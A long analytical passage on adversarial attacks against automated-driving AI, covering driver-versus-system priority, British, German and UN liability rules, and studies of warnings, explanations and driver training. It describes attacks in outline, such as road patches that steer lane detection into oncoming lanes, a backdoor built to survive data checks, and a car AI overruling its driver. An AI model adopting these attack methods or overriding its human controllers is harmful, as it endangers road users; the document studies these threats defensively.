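Even with a 1 in 21 chance of an attack, the driver is more likely to be avoiding a pothole or making a mistake than resisting an attack. The sensible response depends on the action the AI is attempting. Braking usually does limited harm if the AI is wrong, but swerving against a driver who is holding the wheel could put the car into oncoming traffic. A reasonable rule would let the AI brake in an emergency but not steer against firm resistance, and would restrict it further as suspicion of an attack rose.

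An attacker who learned how to set off the detector might use it to switch off emergency braking just before a real obstacle. Designers can limit the damage by having the system disable only the functions that depend on the suspect sensor. If the camera is suspect, the system should first disable evasive steering based on the camera, but it can keep braking that the radar supports.

German law already restricts the Guardian. The *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909), Germany's much-amended road traffic act, requires that drivers be able to override or deactivate a Level 3 system at any time, so a Level 3 system that always had priority over the driver would break this rule.

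Under the rules for Level 4, a technical supervisor, who need not be in the car, can propose a manoeuvre. The car must check the proposal and refuse it if it would endanger anyone. If the car refuses, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. Occupants and the supervisor can also deactivate the automation at any time, which also makes the car stop. So either side can stop the car, but the car's power to refuse does not let it carry out a different plan of its own. A deceived car could still refuse a safe manoeuvre, and stopping in a bad place is risky, but the power to refuse and stop is much narrower than the power to steer evasively.

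### Can a driving system under attack outperform a person?

Arguments about priority depend partly on who drives better during an attack. In *Crash Course*, Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024) ask whether automated vehicles can still outperform human drivers when attackers target the AI. They base their answer on existing literature and did not run an experiment.

One review covered 14 papers on evasion attacks, which manipulate an AI's input while the AI is in use. The reviewers noted whether each attack required access to the model's parameters, access to its output, direct control of its input data, or changes to a physical object. From this they built what they consider a realistic threat model, in which the attacker has little access to the model's design or training data, finds it hard to manipulate the sensors in real time, and must cope with changing weather and traffic.

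Marchiori and colleagues then considered Levels 1 to 5 against four criteria:

| Criterion | Their judgement |
|---|---|
| Ease of attack | Attacks become easier at higher levels, because the AI performs more tasks |
| Response time | A car may detect a limited attacker in time to prompt the driver or take other precautions |
| Recovery time | Higher levels may recover better, because they have to operate without a driver |
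| Adaptability | People adapt better at Levels 1 and 2, while the AI's adaptability can grow from Level 3 |

They conclude that Level 4 can be safer than human driving within its set conditions, provided that attackers cannot reach the model's parameters or tamper with its training data. Level 5 may outperform people in a wider range of situations, but it is also the most demanding case. They recommend keeping model designs secret until better defences exist and defining each system's operating conditions precisely.

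Keeping a car's design secret is a weak defence against an attacker who can buy the car and watch how it responds. JRC notes that attackers can prepare some attacks without knowing the AI's inner design, by gaining access to the car's computer system and monitoring the AI's outputs. Secrecy is also not an option for OpenPilot, whose code is public. The case for secrecy does have some support, because most published sign attacks failed when Wang and colleagues tried them on four production cars, whose designs are not public.

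Marchiori and colleagues argue that at Level 3 an attacker's limited access makes attempts easier to detect, so the driver can take over. This is their least convincing conclusion, because it does not account for the time a takeover needs or for Ma and colleagues' virtual-reality test, in which most people did not take over on their first drive.

The judgement about recovery also confuses what a car is supposed to do with what it can do. A Level 5 car must by definition cope without a driver, but this does not show that it will recover from an attack that its software has not detected. Marchiori and colleagues also leave out attacks on training data because they assume that carmakers will produce and check their own data, but backdoors like VillainNet are designed to survive such checks. The comparison is a set of plausible hypotheses until somebody tests the criteria on a practical testbed,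 as Marchiori and colleagues recommend.

Their criteria are more useful for dividing up the work than for declaring a winner. Combined with the experiments in earlier sections, they suggest something like this:

| Task | Better suited | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a swerve that has begun | The car, through a check independent of the deceived component | The driver usually reacts too late |
| Comparing the camera with radar, maps and earlier measurements | The car | It can do this many times a second without tiring |
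| Reading an altered sign correctly | An attentive driver | People still see a stop sign |
| Predicting that the software will misread it | Neither, reliably | Drivers rarely expect the error, and the car may not detect it |
| Deciding what to do once the car has stopped safely | A person, with information from the car | There is time to think, and the person can look around |

The driver is most useful before the attack takes effect or once the car is safe, but current Level 3 designs tend to call on the driver in between.

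### The case against relying on the driver

At Level 3, using the automation as intended makes a driver less able to take over when it fails. Heikoop and Hagenzieker (2018), in *Working towards a Meaningful Transition of Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, tried to count what people need to drive at each level of automation. Starting with a newly qualified European driver, they listed 128 skills, 254 rules and 64 kinds of knowledge for unfamiliar situations, such as recognising and handling a skid.

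At Level 3, drivers use almost none of the skills from their training while the automation drives. The skills they still need are mostly for preparation, such as checking the tyres and lights. Yet in an emergency they have to take over and perform as if the car were manual. Unused skills decay, so drivers may have to think through actions that were once automatic. Heikoop and Hagenzieker conclude that expecting drivers to perform this well "appears to be misplaced".

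Their counts are less reliable than they look. They found too little research on higher levels of automation, filled many gaps by reasoning, and describe counting the knowledge needed at Level 3 as guesswork. But the argument does not depend on the exact numbers, because a driver who is out of practice still has to recognise an unfamiliar failure and steer at the same time during an attack.

A separate objection is that the driver could become a "moral crumple zone". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined this phrase for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, while a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology and its maker.

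Suppose a dirty-road patch makes a car swerve, and the driver looks up, grabs the wheel and hits a barrier one second later. The car's records would show that the driver was in control at impact. Anyone who looked only at that last second would blame the driver for a crash that was almost unavoidable by then.

One reply is that this argument concerns liability, not whether the driver should be a backup, since the law can protect drivers from blame while still allowing them to help. That seems right, and British law attempts roughly this. But such a law does not stop a manufacturer from counting on the driver in its safety calculations, which can do harm even if no court blames the driver.

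There is also a case for keeping the driver as an imperfect backup. Drivers do not share the software's errors, and even if only a minority take over, they may prevent crashes that the car would not. This is a good reason to keep the steering wheel and the override, but drivers who do not take over would still need an independent lane check.

Some would also worry that a driver with no liability will stop paying attention. A limited duty can address this, for example by requiring drivers to respond to a request or an obvious emergency, but not to detect an attack that the car has missed.

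Heikoop and Hagenzieker use a stricter standard called meaningful human control, which came from debates about autonomous weapons. The system must be able to respond to a human's moral reasons ("tracking"), and people must be able to trace how it reached a decision ("tracing"). A Guardian that overrules a driver trying to protect a motorcyclist fails the tracking condition, even with a human in the driving seat. If nobody can later establish why it swerved, it also fails the tracing condition.

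### Who answers in law

The attacker is the obvious person to blame but may never be found. The harder legal question is who is liable when only the driver, the manufacturer and the insurer are available.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the role of "user-in-charge" for a person who is in a position to control an authorised automated vehicle but is not controlling it while its self-driving feature is on. This person generally commits no offence because of how the vehicle drives. If the car follows false lane lines into another vehicle while the user-in-charge is reading, the user-in-charge is immune from charges such as careless driving.

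The act also covers a driver who grabs the wheel. The driver keeps immunity if the offence results from something the vehicle did beforehand, unless it also results from their own driving then falling below the standard of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". A court would presumably count the sudden swerve among those circumstances. This addresses the moral crumple zone well, because the court has to consider what happened before the driver took over.

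The user-in-charge can lose the immunity by failing to take over after a transition demand, the act's term for a takeover request. In a silent failure there is no demand, so the immunity continues. The user-in-charge can also lose it if the feature is running outside its authorised conditions because of deliberate interference with the vehicle's equipment that they carried out or knew about. A stranger's sticker on a road sign would not meet that description.

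Defendants who claim the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time, so the outcome could depend on the car's records. The official text of August 2024 marks all these provisions as not yet in force.

Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, which is responsible for how it drives, according to the law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. The entity may be the manufacturer. To pass the self-driving test in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously "safely and legally" in the intended locations and circumstances. A regulator could ask whether those circumstances include tampered roads, but a single successful attack would not necessarily prove that the vehicle had failed the test.

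The immunity covers offences, not compensation. *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*, from the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that a 2018 act confirmed insurers' role in compensating victims of accidents involving automated vehicles. Victims can therefore seek compensation from insurers even if nobody identifies the attacker.

German law leaves more of the duty with the driver. A person who switches on a Level 3 system still counts as the driver. Drivers may turn their attention away from the traffic, but must stay alert enough to take over at once if the system asks them to, or if obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using it no longer hold. "At once" means without culpable delay, as a Deutscher Bundestag paper explains, and courts must judge each case separately.

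In the case of the altered patch, whether the driver had to take over would depend on what was obvious. A patch that looks like a repair is not an obvious reason to take over, but a car that keeps drifting towards the next lane probably is, at least once the driver has felt it move. The German driver therefore has less protection than the British user-in-charge, but German law does not seem to require drivers to recognise an attack.

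Germany still holds the vehicle's keeper, usually the owner, strictly liable for compensation. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a report by the German parliament's research service, argues that this protects accident victims without gaps. It is still unclear how insurers and manufacturers should then divide responsibility, and the report calls this, together with alignment with the new European law on AI, the greatest challenge for bringing the technology to market. After an attack, that division determines whether the company that designed the lane detector pays for damage caused by the detector's weakness.

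Cybersecurity law puts duties directly on manufacturers, but it fits attacks on the road less well than attacks on the car. As a condition of approval, UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to run a cybersecurity management system, which JRC describes as a set of measures to reduce risk throughout a vehicle's life. In a 2019 project that JRC also reports, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab remotely entered a commercial car's computer system and steered the car. In separate work, they caused its lane-detection assistance to steer into the oncoming lane. The remote break-in is plainly a matter of cybersecurity, but it is less clear how far the manufacturer's duty extends to attacks like the second, which touched only the road.

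Germany's Level 4 rules raise the same problem. Manufacturers must prove that the vehicle's electronic and electrical architecture, and any architecture connected to it, is secure against attacks. They must also report manipulation of the vehicle or its architecture to the authorities as soon as they detect it. Paint on a road does not manipulate the vehicle or its architecture. Manufacturers must also assess risks and protect critical parts against them, which could cover such paint, but only if the manufacturer identifies it as a risk. These duties do not apply to Level 3 cars.

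The new binding UN regulation on automated driving systems was not yet in force in October 2026. After the June vote that UN News reported, the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management system, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring and reporting once it is on the road. This approach could suit adversarial attacks, since no fixed test can include every future attack and reports from one car could help protect others, but it depends on manufacturers noticing attacks in their data. The regulation governs the approval of vehicles,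 so national law would still determine who pays for a crash.

| Rules | Person in the driving seat | Manufacturer or responsible company | Compensation for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's 2024 act | Generally immune from driving offences while the car drives itself | The authorised entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives | Insurers, under the 2018 act |
| German law, Level 3 | Must respond to requests and obvious circumstances | Share of responsibility unsettled | Keeper's strict liability |
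| UN Regulation 155 | No driver liability set | Must manage cybersecurity risks | Left to national law |
| Draft UN rules for automated driving | No driver liability set | Must show safety and monitor vehicles in use | Left to national law |

Any of these answers may depend on proving that an attack happened, and rain or a road crew could remove the evidence within days. Germany's Level 4 rules require the car to store data after accidents, near misses and unplanned lane changes. The 13 required items include position, speed, acceleration, weather, software version and commands received from outside, but not the camera's images of the road. An investigator with only this data could establish where the car swerved, but might never find out that somebody had altered the road surface.

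## Explanations, warnings and training for the driver

A driver has seconds to work out why a car swerved, whereas investigators can take months. The driver must rely on the view of the road, the feel of the car, whatever the car displays or announces, and anything learned beforehand. Carmakers can change the car's messages, and driving instructors can change some of what drivers learn.

### Four kinds of message

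A car approaching a dirty-road patch could alert its driver that something is wrong, tell the driver what to do, explain what the software perceives, or say that it is uncertain. One message can do several of these, but each needs different information from the car.

| Message | Example on the dirty road | What the car needs to know | If every check in the car is deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | "Warning. Look at the road." | That something may be wrong | No message |
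| Instruction | "Take the wheel and keep straight." | That the software should not be steering, and which way the real lane runs | No message, or a wrong one |
| Explanation | "Steering left to follow the lane." | Only what it has perceived and planned | The message appears and describes the false lane |
| Uncertainty | "Lane position uncertain. Camera and map disagree." | That two measurements conflict, or that its confidence is low | No message |

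Most viewers of the simulated dirty-road crash wanted the alert, which needs the least evidence of trouble but leaves the most to the driver. It may be enough for a stopped lorry, which anyone who looks up can see. But a dirty-road patch looks like a repair, so a driver who looks up may decide that the alert was false and go back to reading.

An instruction helps here because the driver can follow it without finding the hazard. But to tell the driver to "keep straight", the software must establish which way the real lane runs, and if it could do that, it could probably follow the lane without help. "Take the wheel" is more realistic during an attack because it requires only evidence that the software should stop steering. Either instruction can be wrong, and a car that detects a nonexistent obstacle might also tell its driver to brake on an empty motorway.

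The explanation is the only one of these messages that a car can give during a silent failure. The planned path is always based on some detected line or object, which the car can display even when it has not detected a problem. A driver who sees that the real lane runs straight ahead may then notice the error.

An uncertainty warning is only as reliable as the measurement it is based on. A classifier can misidentify an altered stop sign with high confidence, and a driver who saw the confidence score would feel reassured. If a car usually warns drivers when its uncertainty is high, they may also learn to assume that no warning means no problem.

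### When the explanation is wrong too

A message such as "Steering left to follow the lane" can accurately describe what the software is doing even when the software has misidentified the lane. The display then gives a sensible reason for moving left. A driver who was about to grab the wheel might pause to read it, and in Sato and colleagues' simulations the car was out of its lane after 0.9 seconds on average.

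Explanations written by a language model may be more convincing. GPT-4o, for example, described the danger but then cited a misleading sign as its reason for proceeding. A driver who received only that reason would have had a clear and fluent but incorrect justification for not intervening.

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment on how people respond to wrong explanations. In it, 232 people in the United States watched short simulated drives in an automated car, with explanations on the dashboard and in a recorded voice. The drives included a pedestrian crossing in fog, a flat tyre at speed and a driver running a red light. Each scene had three versions. The explanation was correct in the first, described the car's action correctly but gave the wrong reason in the second, and got both the action and the reason wrong in the third. For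 a car that slows for a pedestrian, the three explanations might be "slowing for a pedestrian", "slowing for a red light" and "speeding up because the road is clear".

Participants watched nine scenes in all three versions and rated each video. When the explanation was wrong, they gave lower ratings on all four main questions, which covered how comfortable they were relying on the car, how much they wanted to take control, how satisfied they were with the explanation, and how confident they were in the car's driving. Larger errors lowered the ratings further. The drop in confidence in the car's driving is the strangest result, because the car drove identically in all three versions and only its explanations differed.

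If people notice a wrong explanation and trust the car less as a result, a message about a lane that plainly isn't there might prompt a driver under attack to take over. However, Kaufman and colleagues did not test that case. Their car drove correctly and lawfully in every scene they analysed, and they dropped three of the 27 scenes because the car had broken the speed limit, crossed the centre line in a turn or failed to yield properly.

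| | Explanation matches the road | Explanation does not match the road |
|---|---|---|
| The car drives correctly | Tested | Tested |
| The car drives wrongly | Not tested | Not tested; the dirty-road attack belongs here |

Drivers might or might not notice wrong explanations in the untested cases. In the experiment, a wrong explanation usually contradicted what the car was visibly doing or the reason for it. On a dirty-road patch, the explanation matches the car's movement and is wrong only about the road. Kaufman and colleagues cite research by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in an AI's explanations and believed the system. They suspect that errors are easier to catch in driving, where most adults can judge for themselves. That seems right when the explanation concerns a pedestrian in plain view, but less so when it concerns how software interprets dirt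 on asphalt.

The experiment probably also made errors easier to notice than they would be in a car, because participants watched the same scene three times with different explanations and had nothing else to do. They rated their preference for taking control but could not take it, so the results do not show whether anyone would have taken over. The participants' average age was under 24.

People who knew more about automated vehicles tended to trust them more, and those with more knowledge or more trust tended to give higher ratings. In the earlier student survey, too, students who better understood AI in driving tended to trust it more. Teaching people how automated cars work may therefore do little to make them doubt a false explanation, unless the lesson also covers how the cars fail.

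Explanations shown while the car is moving take time to read and can lead a driver to abandon a correct response, which is an argument for leaving them out. However, they are the only message that works when the car has detected nothing wrong. A compromise is to show what the car perceives without the justification, for instance by drawing the detected lane lines over a picture of the road. Drivers can see at a glance that a drawn line crosses the real lane, but the text "following the lane" sounds right until they check it.

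A picture helps only a driver who is looking at it. It could be a useful second view for a Level 2 driver who already watches the road, but it will do very little for a Level 3 driver who is reading messages.

### Explanations may suit some attacks better than others

The most direct test of explanations during attacks is the Penn State simulator study of Level 3 driving by Li and colleagues. In their preliminary results, the benefit of explanations for drivers' situation awareness appeared to depend on the type of attack. The published abstract does not report the number of drivers, the size of the benefit or any effect on takeovers, so it would be premature to base a car's design on this result.

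Such a difference may arise because an explanation exposes an attack only when the explanation contradicts something the driver can see. The table applies this idea to a display of what the car has perceived. The last column contains judgements, since nobody seems to have measured how quickly drivers notice these mismatches.

| Attack | What the display would show | What an attentive driver sees | How easy is the mismatch to notice? |
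|---|---|---|---|
| Altered stop sign, misread | A speed limit | A stop sign | Easy |
| Altered stop sign, missed | No sign | A stop sign | Harder, because something is missing |
| Dirty-road patch | A lane bending left | A lane running straight | Fairly easy, but perhaps only for a second |
| False obstacle | A vehicle close ahead | An empty road | Easy, though the car may already be braking |
| Hidden obstacle | An empty road | A vehicle ahead | Harder, because something is missing |

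If this is right, explanations should help drivers more when an attack adds something false to the car's picture of the road than when it removes something real. Li and colleagues' full results could test this if their attacks include both kinds.

Research outside driving suggests that people can also rely too much on one part of a display. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) followed lay users of an AI system while researchers subjected the system to several types of cyberattack. The system had a notifications page, a profiles page, a gauge and a quick-access panel. One participant looked at the quick-access panel and then the notifications, a routine he thought would have worked for only one type of attack. He detected none of the attacks of another type. A second participant missed the same type because it did not fit her routine.

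Participants also interpreted the same clue differently. One detected an attack because the gauge behaved oddly, while another noticed odd behaviour but did not think it was a reliable sign of an attack. A third became suspicious of a temperature reading but, after looking at a graph, decided there was no attack.

The interviews covered only a few people, who had time to browse several pages, so they cannot show how often drivers would make such mistakes. But the reassuring graph has an obvious equivalent in a car. If an attack has corrupted the lane lines and the display uses the same lines, a suspicious driver who checks the display will find that it agrees with the steering. A useful check has to use a source the attack has not affected, such as the map or a second sensor.

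### Warnings after the event

Warnings have been tested more thoroughly than explanations, though in cars that were not automated. In *A simulator study assessing the effectiveness of training and warning systems*, Wang, Parker and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 32 drivers aged 18 to 26 (average age 20.4) to four groups of eight. One group received training, another warnings, a third both and the fourth neither.

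The simulator was a complete Ford Fusion surrounded by screens. After an uneventful drive on a rural road with a 35 mph limit, each person completed three more drives of three to four minutes, with a simulated cyberattack near the end of each. In the first, a siren sounded although no emergency vehicle was near. In the next, the engine and airbag warning lights flashed at random. In the last, the experimenter took over the car and made it weave between lanes. All three attacks affected the car itself and were easy to hear, see or feel.

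The warnings combined a dashboard symbol with a recorded voice. For the siren and the dashboard lights, the voice gave a weak alert: "Your comfort and convenience might be impacted. Distraction might be caused." For the weaving car, it gave a more direct alert and an instruction: "Your safety is compromised. Slow down and prepare to pull over."

The table shows how much average speed fell after each attack, in miles per hour. Each column covers half the participants, so the trained drivers include those who also received warnings. In the uneventful drive, people sped up by 4 or 5 mph over the same stretch.

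| Drive | Untrained | Trained | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False siren | 7.6 | 12.9 | 8.9 | 10.7 |
| Flashing dashboard lights | 0.9 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Weaving between lanes | 9.8 | 14.7 | 9.4 | 15.4 |

Only two of these differences were statistically significant. Training made drivers slow down more after the dashboard lights, and warnings made them slow down more when the car weaved. The warnings about comfort and convenience did not significantly change how much drivers slowed down.

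Wang and colleagues suggest that vague warnings have weak and sometimes contradictory effects. This is plausible, since only the warning that told drivers to slow down made them slow down more. But that warning always came in the final drive, with the most frightening event, so the effect of its wording cannot be separated from the effects of severity and order. A better test would use both the vague wording and the instruction to slow down for the same attack.

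The two significant results each have a p-value of 0.03, so neither would remain significant after a standard correction for testing three drives. Some data also seem to be missing, since the degrees of freedom imply that 27 drivers contributed to the siren result, 30 to the dashboard result and only 22 to the weaving result.

The timing of the warnings limits what the experiment can show about dirty-road attacks. Each warning came about five seconds after the attack started, and the researchers say each attack lasted two to four seconds, so drivers heard what to do after the car's first error was over. Five seconds after a dirty-road patch took effect, the car would have been out of its lane for about four seconds. A warning that late might still help a driver stop safely, but it could not prevent a collision with an oncoming lorry.

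The warnings also depended on a perfect detector. The experimenters knew when each attack would begin, so drivers were warned of every attack and received no false warnings. In real traffic, most alarms are likely to be false, so drivers could learn to ignore the voice.

*How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?*, by Parker, Zhang and colleagues, analyses video of the same experiment. The researchers counted 11 kinds of behaviour, from checking the mirrors to slamming on the brakes, and found that drivers looked at the warnings but did not necessarily act on them. The group that received only warnings was not significantly more likely than the control group to pull over.

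In the video coding, people who received warnings looked at the engine and airbag lights at least once on average, while the coders recorded no such looks from anyone else, although the same lights flashed for everybody. The warnings may have drawn attention to the dashboard, or the cameras may have missed some glances, since Parker and colleagues mention that the cameras had a limited view. Looking at the dashboard helps when the problem is there, but a driver whose car is heading into the next lane needs to look at the road.

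### What training changed

The training in this experiment was a set of 12 slides that took 10 to 15 minutes. It covered real incidents, why cars are vulnerable, what an attacker might gain, what could happen and what to do. Participants then answered questions about five situations, and the experimenter corrected any wrong answers.

Training had its clearest effect on whether drivers pulled over. Based on Parker and colleagues' figures, the odds of pulling over were about 6.6 times as high for trained drivers as for the control group (95% interval roughly 2 to 24), and about 52 times as high for drivers who had both training and warnings (about 6 to nearly 480). Intervals this wide are normal with eight people in a group. There is little doubt that training made a difference in that simulator, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

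Wang and colleagues also found more hard braking among trained drivers in all three drives. Whether this is an improvement depends on the attack. Slowing down makes sense when a car weaves by itself, but braking hard when an airbag light flashes may be more dangerous than the light. Drivers are supposed to make way for a siren, so pulling over does not show that they recognised an attack. Some participants pulled over, waited for the siren to stop, drove on, and pulled over again when it restarted.

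In the weaving drive, trained drivers checked their mirrors or changed the number of hands on the wheel 1.8 times on average, compared with 5.2 times for untrained drivers. The researchers conclude that training led people to slow down at once without gathering information about their surroundings. Drivers who stopped sooner may have had less need to keep checking, but a driver who pulls over without looking in the mirror could hit a motorcyclist. Training about attacks should teach drivers to check the mirror before pulling over when there is time.

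A more basic problem is that the trained drivers knew what to expect. They had just spent ten minutes learning about attacks on cars, and one practice question was what they would do if their vehicle changed lanes by itself, which it did soon afterwards. The control group had no such hint, so the results may reflect expectation as much as skill. The lesson in the virtual-reality study had a similar weakness, because everyone had already done the same drive once.

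*Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks* describes an experiment from Old Dominion University on training drivers for attacks during automated driving, which makes it more relevant here than a test in an ordinary car. The researchers randomly assigned people to real training or a placebo programme, then exposed everyone to three kinds of attack in a driving simulator. They measured how well people controlled the car and where they looked.

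A placebo lesson gives both groups the same attention and feeling of having learned something, but it does not equalise their expectations unless it mentions that attacks may occur. The fairest comparison would be to tell both groups about attacks and teach only one how to respond. The eye-movement measurements are also valuable because they can show whether training narrows drivers' attention, as the mirror checks in the Massachusetts experiment suggest.

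Even a well-designed laboratory test may not show whether drivers will remember their training when an attack occurs. Wang and colleagues trained people immediately before they drove and did not examine how long the effect lasted. If a driver meets one attack in about seven years, as in the earlier example, they would have to remember the training for that long or repeat it, and few people remember much from slides they saw seven years ago.

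Wang and colleagues expect older and more experienced drivers to respond even better than their young participants. Such drivers may anticipate hazards better, but those who have had years of trouble-free automation could respond worse. The study included no one over 26, so it provides no evidence for either possibility.

The content of driver training probably matters more than its length. Teaching drivers to recognise altered signs and dirty-road patches has drawbacks, because attackers can change how their attacks look and most dirty asphalt is harmless. A simpler rule would be to take over whenever the car does something the driver would not do, and to work out the reason later. The driver does not have to identify an attack, and the same rule covers software faults, worn markings and strange shadows.

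This rule needs a specific action to go with it. A driver who blames the swerve on ice, as one survey participant did, may steer too gently. Drivers should practise holding the wheel and steering back into the lane, which slides cannot teach. A few minutes in a simulator that pulls gently to one side might be more useful than a longer lecture on cybersecurity. That is a guess, but it would be easy to test against Wang and colleagues' slides.

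The rule would also lead some drivers to take over far too often. In ordinary traffic, an unnecessary takeover on a clear, straight road is usually harmless, although the owner loses some of the convenience they paid for.

### How early the message has to come

Drivers are unlikely to act on a dirty-road patch without a prompt. Sato and colleagues surveyed 100 people online, showing them images of the road at different moments before the attack succeeded. They explained automated lane centring but did not mention security. With the worst-disguised patch, fewer than 25% chose to take over before the attack began to affect the car. Fewer than 20% chose to do so 2.5 or 3 seconds before the car would leave its lane, which is roughly when an average driver would have to start reacting. The researchers added the patches digitally, which may have made them look less natural and easier to spot. The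 participants were also studying the pictures, so a driver who is reading messages would presumably do worse.

By a rough calculation, a spoken warning must begin at least 3.6 seconds before the car reaches the point where the patch takes effect. This assumes that the warning lasts two seconds, about as long as those Wang and colleagues used, that the driver needs another 2.5 seconds to react once it ends, and that the car leaves its lane 0.9 seconds after the patch takes effect (2 + 2.5 − 0.9 = 3.6). A tone or a couple of words might take only half a second, which would reduce the lead time to 2.1 seconds. For a comfortable takeover of eight to ten seconds, the warning has to come 7.1 to 9.1 seconds ahead.

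| Message | Time before the patch takes effect | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone or a couple of words | 2.1 seconds | 35 metres | 76 metres |
| Two-second spoken sentence | 3.6 seconds | 60 metres | 130 metres |
| Comfortable takeover | 7.1–9.1 seconds | 120–150 metres | 260–330 metres |

The first two rows are close to the minimum for an attentive driver. They leave out the time the driver needs to look up or find the wheel, and the time the car needs to respond to the steering. A driver might start to react before a sentence ends, which would save a little time. The 0.9 seconds is an average from particular simulated roads and would vary with the speed and the patch.

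Even so, the table shows that replacing a two-second sentence with a half-second signal cuts the distance the car travels during the warning by 25 metres at 60 km/h and 54 metres at 130 km/h. It also shows that a comfortable takeover requires a warning well before the car reaches the patch. A camera is unlikely to identify a suspicious piece of asphalt 300 metres away, so a warning that early would probably have to come from a map or from other cars that had trouble at the same spot.

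An early warning is more likely to be false, because the car has had less time to gather evidence. An early instruction to the driver is worthwhile where other cars have reported trouble, but elsewhere a single alarm justifies only a mild precaution, such as slowing slightly.

### What to say, and what to leave out

The driver may cancel even a mild precaution if the car doesn't explain it. An unobtrusive message on the display could prevent this. However, most alarms are false, so a message such as "Slowing: lane markings unclear" will often appear when the driver can see that the markings are perfect. Kaufman and colleagues' results suggest that drivers would then lose confidence in the car's driving as well as in the message. "Slowing to check the lane" would be true whether or not the alarm is genuine.

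The same reasoning applies to using the word "attack" in a warning. At the attack rate in the earlier example, a car that announced an attack would nearly always be wrong, even if two independent detectors agreed. The warning "Lane position may be wrong" covers attacks, worn paint and shadows, and gives the driver the same reason to take the wheel as an attack warning would.

The amount of detail should depend on the time available:

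| Time before the patch takes effect | What the driver should get | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 seconds or more | "Take the wheel. Lane markings ahead may be unreliable." | Probabilities and any claim about intent |
| About 2 to 10 seconds | A distinctive tone and "Take the wheel" | The reason |
| Less than about 2 seconds | A tone, while the car itself tries to limit the swerve | All words |
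| Once the car is safe | A full explanation | Causes that nobody has established |

In the middle of this range, the instruction should come before the reason, so the driver can act without waiting for the rest. Wang and colleagues chose commands for their warnings because earlier research favoured them under stress and time pressure. They combined sound with a picture because most people in their design sessions preferred that. Sound is essential for a Level 3 driver who is looking elsewhere, and the car could also interrupt whatever is on the screen.

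Drivers may not like the messages that help them most. Kaufman and colleagues cite a simulator study by Koo and colleagues in which people drove more safely when the car gave both its action and its reason, but preferred to hear the reason alone. They also mention their own earlier work on an AI driving coach, where too much information overwhelmed people. Preference surveys are therefore a poor way to choose urgent messages, especially since people answering at a computer don't have to use the explanation while the car is leaving its lane.

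Giving drivers an instruction without a reason also has weaknesses. A driver who hears only "take the wheel" may look at the road, find nothing wrong and hand control straight back. An instruction that drivers obey without checking is also the most useful message for an attacker to fake. Training could help with the first problem if it taught drivers that they may not be able to see the hazard, and that they will get the reason once they have control.

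According to *Research Overview*, Yiqi Zhang's lab at Penn State uses a computational model of human information processing to predict how drivers handle warnings and how interface designs affect their performance. Designers could use such a model to rule out messages that take too long to process, without testing every wording on people. The model could not show whether drivers believe a message about a hazard they cannot see unless someone first collected data on that.

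Drivers have time for a detailed explanation only once the car has stopped or they have settled into manual driving. Fernandez and colleagues intend their language-model tool for this stage, when it can compare records of the drive with traffic rules. Any explanation should separate measurements from guesses. For example, the driver could be told, "The camera showed the lane turning left, but the map showed it running straight. The cause is unknown." This is less satisfying than confidently blaming ice or hackers, but it gives the driver a good reason to distrust the car's lane detection on the next stretch of road, whatever the weather.

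## When to hand control over and when to give it back

The car has to warn the driver while there is still enough time to act. If it then takes control back too early, it may follow the same false lane again.

### Dividing up the time budget

A driver who takes over has to notice that something is wrong, understand what the car is about to do, react by moving hands or feet, and then manoeuvre out of danger. These steps are easiest to add up as distances, in metres, since the manoeuvre uses road as well as time.

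At 72 km/h, a car covers 20 metres per second and reaches a hazard 100 metres ahead in 5 seconds. The driver cannot use all of that time to decide what to do, because braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, takes about 33 metres. Braking therefore has to begin within the first 67 metres, which leaves 3.3 seconds to notice, understand and react. Gentle braking, at 2 metres per second squared, takes the full 100 metres, so the driver would have to brake instantly.

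The table compares two drivers in this situation. The times are invented, although the attentive driver's total matches the 2.5-second reaction time that Sato and colleagues use.

| | Driver watching the road | Driver reading messages |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Understanding | 1 second | 1.5 seconds |
| Reacting | 1 second | 1 second |
| Distance covered before braking | 50 metres | 80 metres |
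| Distance needed to stop | 33 metres | 33 metres |
| Outcome | Stops 17 metres short | Hits the hazard at about 46 km/h |

Real drivers overlap the stages of a takeover. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, recorded the eye movements, arm muscle activity and steering of 15 drivers as they took over on a test rig and steered around an obstacle. Some chose a lane and made small exploratory wheel movements while still taking in the scene. The drivers hardly steered during the first second after the takeover instruction, overcorrected between about two and six seconds, and settled down after six.

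Skilled drivers took in the scene faster than novices. Drivers also took it in faster when they had less time, but the researchers suspect that they understood less of it. In the 100-metre example, a driver who tried to steer around the hazard would still be overcorrecting while passing it. The drivers studied were also responding to an instruction, so the stages don't include the time it takes to notice a silent failure.

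### Taking over when the car gives no warning

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, measured how people respond when automated steering goes wrong without an alarm. They recruited 20 staff and students at the University of Leeds, with an average age of 25, and excluded one from the analysis. In a simulator that did not move, each person supervised a car travelling at 29 km/h around a bend on a road 3 metres wide. Participants kept their hands loosely on the wheel and could take over by pulling a paddle behind it.

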